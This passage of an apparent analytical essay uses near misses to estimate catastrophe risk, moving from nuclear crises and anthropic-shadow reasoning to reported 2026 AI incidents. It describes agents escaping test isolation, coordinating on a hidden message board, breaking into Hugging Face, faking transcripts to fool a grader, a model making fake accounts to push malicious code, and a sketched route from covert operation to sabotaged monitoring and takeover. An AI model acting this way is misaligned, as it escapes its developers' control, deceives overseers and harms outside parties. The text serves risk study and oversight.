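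Counting survival as evidence is better supported than ignoring it. It gives the right answer in the roulette game, it follows from both standard rules in the simple case, and the best argument against it needs assumptions that do not fit nuclear weapons. But survival is only moderate evidence, favoring 1% closeness over 10% by 6.7 to 1. An analyst who had studied the barriers and thought 10% closeness nine times as likely as 1% should still slightly favor 10% after counting survival.

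### When many people would survive

This bias is strongest for events that nobody could survive, but a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors who could see that it had happened. The table below uses the formula from Ćirković and colleagues to show how much difference this makes. Q is the chance that somebody in the analyst's position would still exist after a nuclear war. The middle columns show how likely such a person is to find no war in their past after 20 near misses.

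| Q | No war in the past if c = 10% | No war in the past if c = 1% | Ratio favoring 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 58% | 98% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 22% | 90% | 4.2 |
| 90% | 13% | 83% | 6.3 |
| 100% | 12% | 82% | 6.7 |

If half of all potential observers would survive a nuclear war, then even someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow (the argument that nobody can observe a catastrophe that leaves no survivors) should still count most of the evidence from the absence of such a war. We are not living after a nuclear war, as most observers would be if each near miss had had a 10% chance of causing one.

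The right value of Q depends on who counts as an observer. Turchin agrees that a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone, but he counts only people who can understand ideas like the anthropic shadow. Few of them might be left, because a war would destroy the main university cities. In the forum discussion *nuclear war anthropics*, one commenter guesses that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in the subject, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Turchin's definition is strangely narrow, since a farmer with no interest in philosophy could still notice that there had been a nuclear war.

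Turchin takes survival into account when discussing nuclear war. He argues that if such a war typically came within about 10 years, we would be unlikely to find ourselves 75 years into the nuclear age. He thinks the record fits a typical wait of 100 years better than one of 10 or 1,000.

Another commenter in the same discussion imagines a family that has owned a shop in Washington, D.C., for generations. A nuclear war would probably have killed them, so the commenter thinks they should learn less from its absence than a family in New Zealand would. The commenter adds that the Washington family should even discount what the New Zealanders say, as people discount reports from a drug company that might be hiding bad results. But the two families, like Jack and Jill, know the same history and had no influence over it. The drug company comparison also fails, because the company chooses which results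 to publish, while the New Zealanders would have reported a war just as readily as peace.

The anthropic shadow has almost no effect on the record of smaller nuclear events, because most people would survive them. If the Goldsboro bomb had exploded in 1961, nearly everyone outside the area would have lived. Those who accept the shadow and those who reject it can therefore both treat the absence of accidental nuclear explosions, and of limited nuclear attacks since 1945, as evidence. In a model like Hellman's, even someone who accepts the shadow can use the peaceful record to estimate the chance of first use, and has to set it aside only when estimating the chance of escalation to full-scale war.

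### A surplus of near misses as a test

If the anthropic shadow hides nuclear wars, it might still leave signs in events that people survived. *Nuclear war anthropics* discusses a December 2021 conversation between podcast host Julia Galef and philosopher Toby Ord. Galef would have given many of the famous near misses about a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. But together these estimates make the absence of war very surprising, so she doubted her ability to make them. With ten such cases, the chance of avoiding war in all of them would be 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Ord agreed that such a high combined risk suggests something may be wrong with the estimates.

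*Nuclear war anthropics* proposes a different explanation. If the anthropic shadow had distorted the record, each estimate could be reasonable even though their total looked impossible, because only people in worlds that got lucky would be alive to add them up. On this view, a surplus of near misses is a sign of the shadow.

But overestimating how close the crises came to war would produce the same surplus. Suppose Galef had been 70% confident that each crisis had a 25% chance of war and 30% confident that the chance was 2%. After ten escapes, her confidence in 25% should fall to about 14%. One commenter argues that if a small miracle and a large one could both explain why we are alive, we should expect the small one. Being wrong about a few dozen words in a history book is a much smaller miracle than surviving ten crises that each had a 25% chance of war.

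Selection also does not increase the number of near misses that survivors find. If near misses happen at random 0.25 times a year and 10% of them end everything, survivors will find about 0.225 a year, because their records cannot include the fatal ones. Over 80 years that is 18 instead of 20. A surplus can only mean too many near misses for the number of catastrophes, and to recognize one, an analyst needs to know how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe.

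Turchin borrows a ratio from industry of 50 to 100 near misses per accident and applies it to nuclear war. He counts about 15 publicly accepted nuclear near misses in 75 years. At 100 near misses per war, this implies one war every 500 years and an 86% chance of having avoided one so far. If half of the near misses are still secret and the ratio is 50 to 1, it implies one war every 125 years and about a 55% chance of having avoided one. Avoiding war would not have taken much luck in either case, so Turchin concludes that the anthropic shadow over nuclear war is weak. This is more reassuring than his earlier essay, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, which suggested that we might live in an improbable world. But the borrowed ratio assumes that each near miss had only a 1% to 2% chance of becoming a war. With Galef's 25%, the same 15 near misses would leave only a 1.3%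 chance of having avoided war.

Seeing which barrier stopped each near miss would be more informative. Suppose 100 false alarms each had four barriers to get past. If every barrier failed half the time, about six alarms would be expected to stop at the last one, compared with about 0.1 if every barrier failed a tenth of the time. Survivors can make this comparison without relying on the fact that they survived, because it uses only alarms that did no harm. Several alarms that had stopped at the last barrier would be a bad sign whether or not having survived biases the estimate.

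The analyst would need a complete list of alarms for this. The closest available is the US conference record for 1977 to 1983, in which fewer than 1% of the alarms went past the first stage. This suggests that the barriers usually held, at least in the early stages and in years without a crisis like the one in 1962.

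## AI near misses disclosed after the event

Some near misses with AI systems are recorded in detailed logs, whereas analysts of nuclear near misses had no complete record of what the people involved did and thought. Developers usually log the commands a system runs during a test, and often the reasoning it writes as it works, so outsiders can learn what happened within weeks. But the developer holds the log, decides who may read it, and has a commercial interest in how the incident is reported.

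### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its AI models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

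Many of the agents got around both restrictions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack and said most had failed, but enough succeeded for the agents to run their own commands on its servers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets.

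This was a real accident with modest damage, and also a near miss for something worse, such as agents doing the same to a hospital network or permanently escaping their developer's control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says it shows that AI agents could escape human control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the company's practices could put critical infrastructure at risk. METR, the most independent of the three sources, gives no view on whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. The best evidence about the event therefore does not address closeness, c.

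### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack on July 21, describing the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and saying they had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face also thought the models were looking for answers. News outlets such as KQED, a public broadcaster in California, repeated OpenAI's explanation.

METR reached a different conclusion five weeks later. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read a published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the flag. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's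 version of the test had no such check.

OpenAI's August post partly agrees. It still lists looking up solutions as a main cause, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of what they believed about the grader.

Faking the evidence of how one got an answer goes beyond the ordinary cheating of copying it, because it is an attempt to deceive whoever checks the work. METR found agents trying to tamper with their own transcripts for this purpose. In the cases it saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated grader and never about fooling people, which is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's first account left all of this out, but that doesn't have to mean it was hiding anything, since it had connected its agents to the break-in only the day before.

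Both August accounts also cite the test itself as a cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some tasks had no solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### An outside investigation on the company's terms

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data. OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the agents' earlier behavior in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate.

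OpenAI could also remove any non-public information before publication. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained the main model. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This assurance is more credible than a government's promise about the blacked-out lines in a declassified file, because METR had seen the material and did not work for OpenAI.

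METR has some conflict of interest, however, because it depends on companies inviting it in and did not want to discourage them from doing so again. In a footnote, METR admits that this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The wording is probably gentler than the facts warrant, but there is little reason to doubt the counts.

Access made a large difference to the findings. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On METR's third visit, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR says it substantially revised its report after each return visit. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, the only independent account would have been the one they wrote after two days.

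Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that they made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR did not notice the reviewing agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

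### When OpenAI knew

The attack ended on July 13, and eight days later the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Vadim Orlov's account of submarine B-59 took 33 years to become public. The length of the lag depends on which disclosure is counted, as it does for the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who disclosed it | Days since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
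| July 16 | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 3 |
| July 21 | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI | 8 |
| August 26 | The agents' reasoning, and the warning signs OpenAI had missed | METR and OpenAI | 44 |
| November 16 | OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control | California | 126 |

The missed warning signs go back to May 12, when agents in training first messaged one another, according to OpenAI's August post. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who handled it did not understand what the agents had been doing. They fixed some weaknesses, which also erased the message board, and let testing resume. Within days, the agents had built another board. As at the Davis-Besse reactor, the people who needed a warning had not received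 it.

Sources disagree about how OpenAI found out about the attack. Its August post states that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff connected the alert to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI then notified the company. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The alert and the messages between the two companies should have timestamps, so a court could settle this fairly easily. In both accounts, OpenAI noticed the attack only days after it ended. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI already knew by then.

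California's most useful disclosure concerns how many incidents went unreported. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. If so, the public knew of at most about a third of them. Nuclear historians have never had a comparable figure for the share of incidents that governments disclose. But the figure covers only incidents that OpenAI noticed, and it depends on what investigators counted as losing control.

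Legal pressure probably helped produce those numbers. On August 4, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion. Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24, and California served one on September 30. OpenAI also volunteered some cases, including six that CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes.

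The complaint is still one side's case, and it makes its allegations "based on information and belief," a weaker standard than testimony under oath. The state has a reason to call the attack "entirely foreseeable," since that makes OpenAI look negligent, and OpenAI has a reason to call it "unprecedented," though an event can be both. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. If the case reaches trial, engineers may have to testify under oath about what they saw in May, but a settlement could prevent that testimony.

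### The Chinese ship

The second case has no published log. Lillis and Cohen described it on September 18, 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

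The two reporters work for CNN, and nuclear-news (2026), an antinuclear website, reposted their story under the same title. According to the story, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officers are used to trusting. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

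All the sources are anonymous. Four described the plan to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, two said that military aircraft were already in the air, and only one said that the report "almost started a war." CNN could not learn what the cargo was or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The four sources might all have heard about the episode at the same briefing, in which case their agreement would be little stronger as evidence than a single account.

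The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. CNN's headline called the incident a close call. On the same day, the technology site Engadget presented one source's opinion in the headline *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), though it did add "report says." Ten days later, The Intercept published *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) with no such qualification. Biddle wrote that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species." The Intercept's 2015 headline about the Okinawa launch order had also left out the doubt. Biddle argues that people who fear rogue AI are ignoring a more immediate military danger. That may be a good argument, but it gave him a reason to make the incident sound as dangerous as possible.

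Several more things would have had to go wrong before a war began:

1. The officials who checked the report miss the error, and the boarding goes ahead.
2. The boarding turns violent and people die.
3. China responds with force instead of protests and demands for compensation.
4. Neither government stops the fighting before it becomes a war.

If the chances of these steps are 50%, 10%, 10% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of war is 0.1%. Doubling all four gives 1.6%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out less likely routes to war, such as a military response to a boarding in which nobody died. Someone who thinks the incident "almost" started a war would have to assign much higher probabilities to these steps. Human extinction would also require the war to become nuclear and then to kill everyone.

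A rough precedent that did not involve AI is the 1993 search of the Yinhe, a Chinese cargo ship that US intelligence wrongly concluded was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff lasting weeks, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia with China's agreement and found no such ingredients, and the two countries did not fight. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed search, so the first two steps should have higher probabilities than the Yinhe case suggests.

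CNN's sources do not explain why officials took another look, which is the most important missing fact. If the military always reviews the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, the barrier worked as intended and would probably work again. If one officer happened to be suspicious, the escape owed more to luck. The story therefore gives little basis for estimating c. It does show that AI can weaken a barrier without any intent to deceive, because a false claim looks more reliable when it is formatted as a finished intelligence report.

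### What developers have to report

Three sets of rules now require, or soon will require, developers of the most advanced AI models to report some incidents to a government.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
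| EU AI Act | In force for these models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

These laws are better at capturing accidents than near misses. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether that includes agents that tampered with transcripts to fool a grader. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, and the AI Act exempts models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. About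 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release.

US nuclear plants have to report the failure of a safety function even if nothing else goes wrong, which made precursor analysis possible. METR has proposed bringing AI incident reporting closer to that system. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

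Even when a developer does report, the public may learn little, because California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Johnston had accused OpenAI of failing even that standard when it released a new coding model. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, so outsiders cannot conclude from a lack of news that no violations occurred.

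Employees are the other route to disclosure. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the protected recipients. EU whistleblower protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

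Private contracts can undermine these protections. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them. Before then, any risk estimate based on former employees' public statements would have relied on people with a financial reason to stay silent.

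Dismissals can also discourage disclosure, and outsiders would find them hard to interpret. For example, a developer might fire a safety researcher for mishandling confidential information, and the researcher might reply that the real offense was speaking frankly to an outside evaluator. Neither statement would be strong evidence. A company would probably give the same explanation whether the employee had committed a genuine breach or had only embarrassed it, and an employee who had broken a reasonable rule might still sincerely believe that they had been doing their job. Both accounts could be true, since someone can break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something important about safety.

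The messages between the researcher and the evaluator would be better evidence. The evaluator should have its own copies, so the developer would not be the only one holding them. Outsiders would still see them only if the evaluator agreed to publish them or a court ordered their release.

Such a firing could discourage later disclosures, regardless of who was right. Suppose ten employees know about an incident and each independently has a 20% chance of telling an outside evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If the firing cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that the evaluator hears from anyone falls to 40%. An analyst who heard about fewer incidents afterward could easily conclude that the developer's models had become safer.

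### Logs instead of memories

The agents' written reasoning is unusual evidence because they produced it during the event, before anyone knew how it would end. Declassified files have the same advantage. METR was struck that the agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, although they tried hard to alter the record of their actions. But written reasoning may not fully reflect what drives a model's behavior. It also contains mistakes, such as the agents' belief in a check that did not exist.

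The agents could change the logs, the main record of what they did, in a way that a witness's faulty memory cannot change a ship's deck log. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples it noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. By July 19, agents had also gained enough control over OpenAI's systems to edit or delete messages on the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents for METR until July 20. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely.

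The logs also show what different agents did in the same situation, whereas historians could not determine what others would have done in Stanislav Petrov's place. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, often after noting that the attack was outside their task or unethical. A few refused, and one wrote that it was "clearly unethical." A report that quoted only the refusals would have made the agents' restraint look like a reliable barrier. The 533 responses were not independent, however, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and they were influencing one another.

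OpenAI used the logs to assess a different barrier, monitoring of the agents' reasoning. It had no such monitoring during these tests, but it reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is better evidence than a general's assurance that someone would have caught the error. But OpenAI also used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior. If the monitor it tested included those changes, it would have an advantage on the old transcripts that it would not have against a new kind of attack, much as people who know how a crisis ended find the clues obvious.

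A fairer test would be to run the same model many times under similar conditions, in a securely isolated copy of the original setup, and count how often it attacked outside systems or went further than it did in July. An AI model can repeat a task thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis. METR could not run this test because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. That was a sensible precaution, but the model is the best available source of evidence about the incident, and only OpenAI can make it available for testing.

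## What near misses can say about the probability of an AI catastrophe

The same AI incident can be a near miss for one catastrophe and irrelevant to another, so an estimate must first specify the catastrophe. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue aims their developers never intended and nobody can stop them. In large-scale misuse, people use AI to cause mass harm, for example by designing a biological weapon. In military escalation, AI errors help start or widen a war.

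The table applies this to three incidents from 2026, including one not yet discussed. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave several models a hacking challenge and left their internet access on. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. No real-world harm followed.

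| Incident | Loss of control | Large-scale misuse | Military escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Agents escaped isolation and attacked a company | Shows skills that criminals could use | Little bearing |
| Fake accounts in the AISI test | A model attacked people outside its task | Shows skills that criminals could use | Little bearing |
| False report about a Chinese ship | Little bearing | Little bearing | The military prepared to board |

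As in industry, the definition of a near miss matters. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering to AI, defines a near miss as an unwanted event that causes no loss but could have "under different conditions or in a different environment." Almost any malfunction fits this definition, so near misses counted this way would need a very low closeness, c.

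### From one incident to a catastrophe

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that containment is generally weak at the leading AI developers, meaning that agents can often get out of their test environments. The analyst also thinks an incident like the Hugging Face attack is three times as likely if containment is weak as if it is strong. After the incident, the odds of weak containment triple from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

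That is a large change, but weak containment is only the beginning of a route to catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes a possible route in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Agents set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company. They draw newer models into it and sabotage the company's monitoring. As staff hand over more work, the agents come to control the company, and once governments and militaries depend on its systems, the agents can seize power. With invented probabilities, the chain might look like this:

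1. Agents set up a covert operation inside a developer (20% if containment is weak, 2% if it is strong).
2. Staff fail to remove it before it spreads to newer models (20%).
3. It gains enough power to resist governments (10%).
4. The result is a catastrophe (50%).

Before the incident, the first step has a probability of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. Afterward it is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2%, or 6.5%. The attack barely tested the other three steps, so they keep their old values, which multiply to 1%. The risk of catastrophe by this route therefore rises from 0.038% to 0.065%, an increase of less than 0.03 percentage points, even though the analyst's belief in weak containment rose by 15 points.

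The relative increase, a factor of 1.7, is less comforting. It would be larger if the barriers shared a common cause of failure. A company that is careless about containment may be careless about monitoring too. Suppose staff would miss the covert operation 40% of the time at a developer with weak containment and 10% of the time at one with strong containment. The risk then more than doubles, from 0.049% to 0.11%. In this example it can't rise by more than a factor of 2.5, because the probability assigned to weak containment rose by that factor.

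### How disclosure changes the update

This calculation assumes that the public would have heard about the incident whether containment was weak or strong. The next table varies that assumption. The assumed chance of a serious incident in a year is 60% if containment is weak and 20% if it is strong, which keeps the ratio of three. The starting probability of weak containment is still 10%.

| Chance that an incident becomes public | Weak containment, after news of an incident | Weak containment, after a year without news |
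|---|---|---|
| Always | 25% | 5.3% |
| One time in three | 25% | 8.7% |
| One time in ten | 25% | 9.6% |
| 30% if containment is weak, 90% if strong | 10% | 10% |

In the first three rows, secrecy doesn't change how alarming news of a near miss is, but it removes most of the reassurance from a year without any. In the last row, careless developers are also more secretive, and the analyst learns nothing from either news or silence. The second row is close to what California alleges about OpenAI.

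A different kind of selection would make the news more alarming: failures may become public only when they affect outsiders. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* and *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* both argue that the public might know nothing of OpenAI's failures if the agents had not hit an outside company. If that selection holds, and such incidents are six times as likely when containment is weak, the analyst should move from 10% to 40%. The argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which found incidents by searching its own records and published them on July 30. But Anthropic did so nine days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the break-in, so it may also have been responding to outside pressure.

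Several incidents do not always justify several updates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Multiplying by three for each case would raise the odds of weak containment to 81 to 9, a probability of 90%. But all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error connected Claude to the internet although Claude had been told it had no connection. That one mistake explains most of what the four cases have in common, so the probability should be much closer to the 25% that a single update would give.

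### Warning, reassurance or neither

Many safety researchers read the 2026 incidents as warnings that should raise the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." She expects agents to be able to set up a covert operation within about six months, and doubts there will be another warning this clear, because later agents could hide their actions better. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts more escapes unless AI development slows, since securing computers well enough to contain AI will probably take years. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security think tank IST, lists the attack as a sign that loss of control is approaching.

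Cotra's 50% describes how far along the route the agents seemed to be. Like "one switch away," it is not an estimate of c.

Developers tend to stress which safeguards were off during the tests and what they have fixed since. OpenAI notes that its models were operating under reduced safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same point about Claude. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from known misalignment, meaning known tendencies to act against the developer's intentions, is likely to be mitigated. On this reading, contained incidents show that the later barriers hold and that people learn from failures, so c is low and falling.

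The record supports part of that. According to IST, Hugging Face detected the intruder largely with its own AI-based defenses. OpenAI noticed the attack only days after it had ended. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed its incident because of unusual data transfers out of its systems. So the barrier that worked best was a victim with good defenses, but the next step on Cotra's route, a covert operation inside the developer, would have no outside victim to raise the alarm.

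Others argue that the incidents are weak evidence in either direction, because the systems that could cause a catastrophe do not exist yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's report treats experience with earlier models as a reason to trust newer ones, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. If they do, a long run of harmless incidents in 2026 would be poor evidence about the models of 2028.

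Pessimists can hold this view too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, before any of these incidents, that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts the incidents in some detail. But a reader who was already 95% convinced by the 2025 book would reach only 98% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3.

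The three views predict different things about the next few generations of models:

- If the incidents are warnings, later ones should get further along the chain. Agents might hide from human investigators, survive an attempt to shut them down, or copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside computer. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance to confirmation that the July agents had taken OpenAI's weights. The chance that it happened is presumably higher than the chance of proof by that date.
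- If correction works, developers should catch similar behavior sooner each time, and a weakness they have fixed should not cause another incident. The message board that OpenAI's agents rebuilt within days is evidence against this, though from before the company understood the problem.
- If today's systems say little about later ones, the rate of misbehavior in one generation should fail to predict the rate in the next. Researchers could test this by publishing their predictions before each release.

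My own weighting isn't needed to see that the first and third can both be true.

 An incident can be a good warning about the systems of the next six months and a poor guide to those of 2030.

### Systems that change while analysts measure them

A Soviet warning satellite or a US bomb switch stayed much the same for years, so incidents from different years were evidence about the same equipment. But developers replace AI models within months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

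If the near-miss rate grew at the same pace, an analyst who estimated it by counting a year's incidents would underestimate the rate at the end of that year by a factor of 2.6 and the next year's average by a factor of ten. Shorter counting periods would reduce the error but contain very few incidents.

The trend is in dispute. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although one kind of systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that results on real work look very different from METR's. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew much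 more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right, incidents go out of date more slowly.

The near-miss rate also doesn't have to follow capability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. Infosecurity Magazine gives AISI's total for all models as 10 of 122, which leaves one in the other 79 runs. Mythos 5's rate was therefore about 16 times that of the other models tested in the same month, and a developer could cut λ sharply by replacing a single model. But a more capable model that misbehaves half as often, and is five times as likely to cause a catastrophe when it does, raises the yearly risk by a factor of 2.5.

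Rates per run are more useful than rates per year because developers keep running more agents, but they still depend on which runs the analyst counts. Anthropic found its first three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found only the four incidents it already knew about, or about 1 in 120 million. The larger search suggests that Anthropic had missed few incidents, but it is weak evidence of how often Claude attacks outsiders when it has the chance, since most of those runs probably gave it no chance to do so.

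### Rerunning an incident

OpenAI locked away the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, but Mythos 5 went through AISI's test 43 times, which already amounts to a small experiment. Nine of those runs were unsanctioned, for a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%.

AISI also built simulated copies of its test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, as it had in the original incident, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

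These results bear on the common excuse that a model attacked only because it believed nobody was real. Better information might stop a model that sincerely believes this, but one that can recognize the harm when asked, and attacks anyway, needs a different safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

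In a rerun, unlike in the original event, the model may notice that it is in a copy. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. If the cause was improved training, the near-miss rate has fallen, but if the models only became better at recognizing tests, the rate in real use might not have changed. To settle this, researchers would have to vary how realistic the copy looks and see whether behavior changes with it, rather than do more reruns of the same kind. Anthropic's alignment researchers use a similar approach elsewhere, changing details of a scenario and checking how often the behavior recurs.

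So far, reruns have measured how often a model takes the first harmful step. How close an incident came to catastrophe also depends on what defenders, companies and governments would have done next, and researchers have to make assumptions about all of them in a simulation. Estimating the probability of rare outcomes also takes many runs. By the rule of three, researchers would need 3,000 runs without a severe escalation to put its probability below 0.1%, and that limit would apply only to the model and setup they tested.

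### Incidents in quantitative risk models

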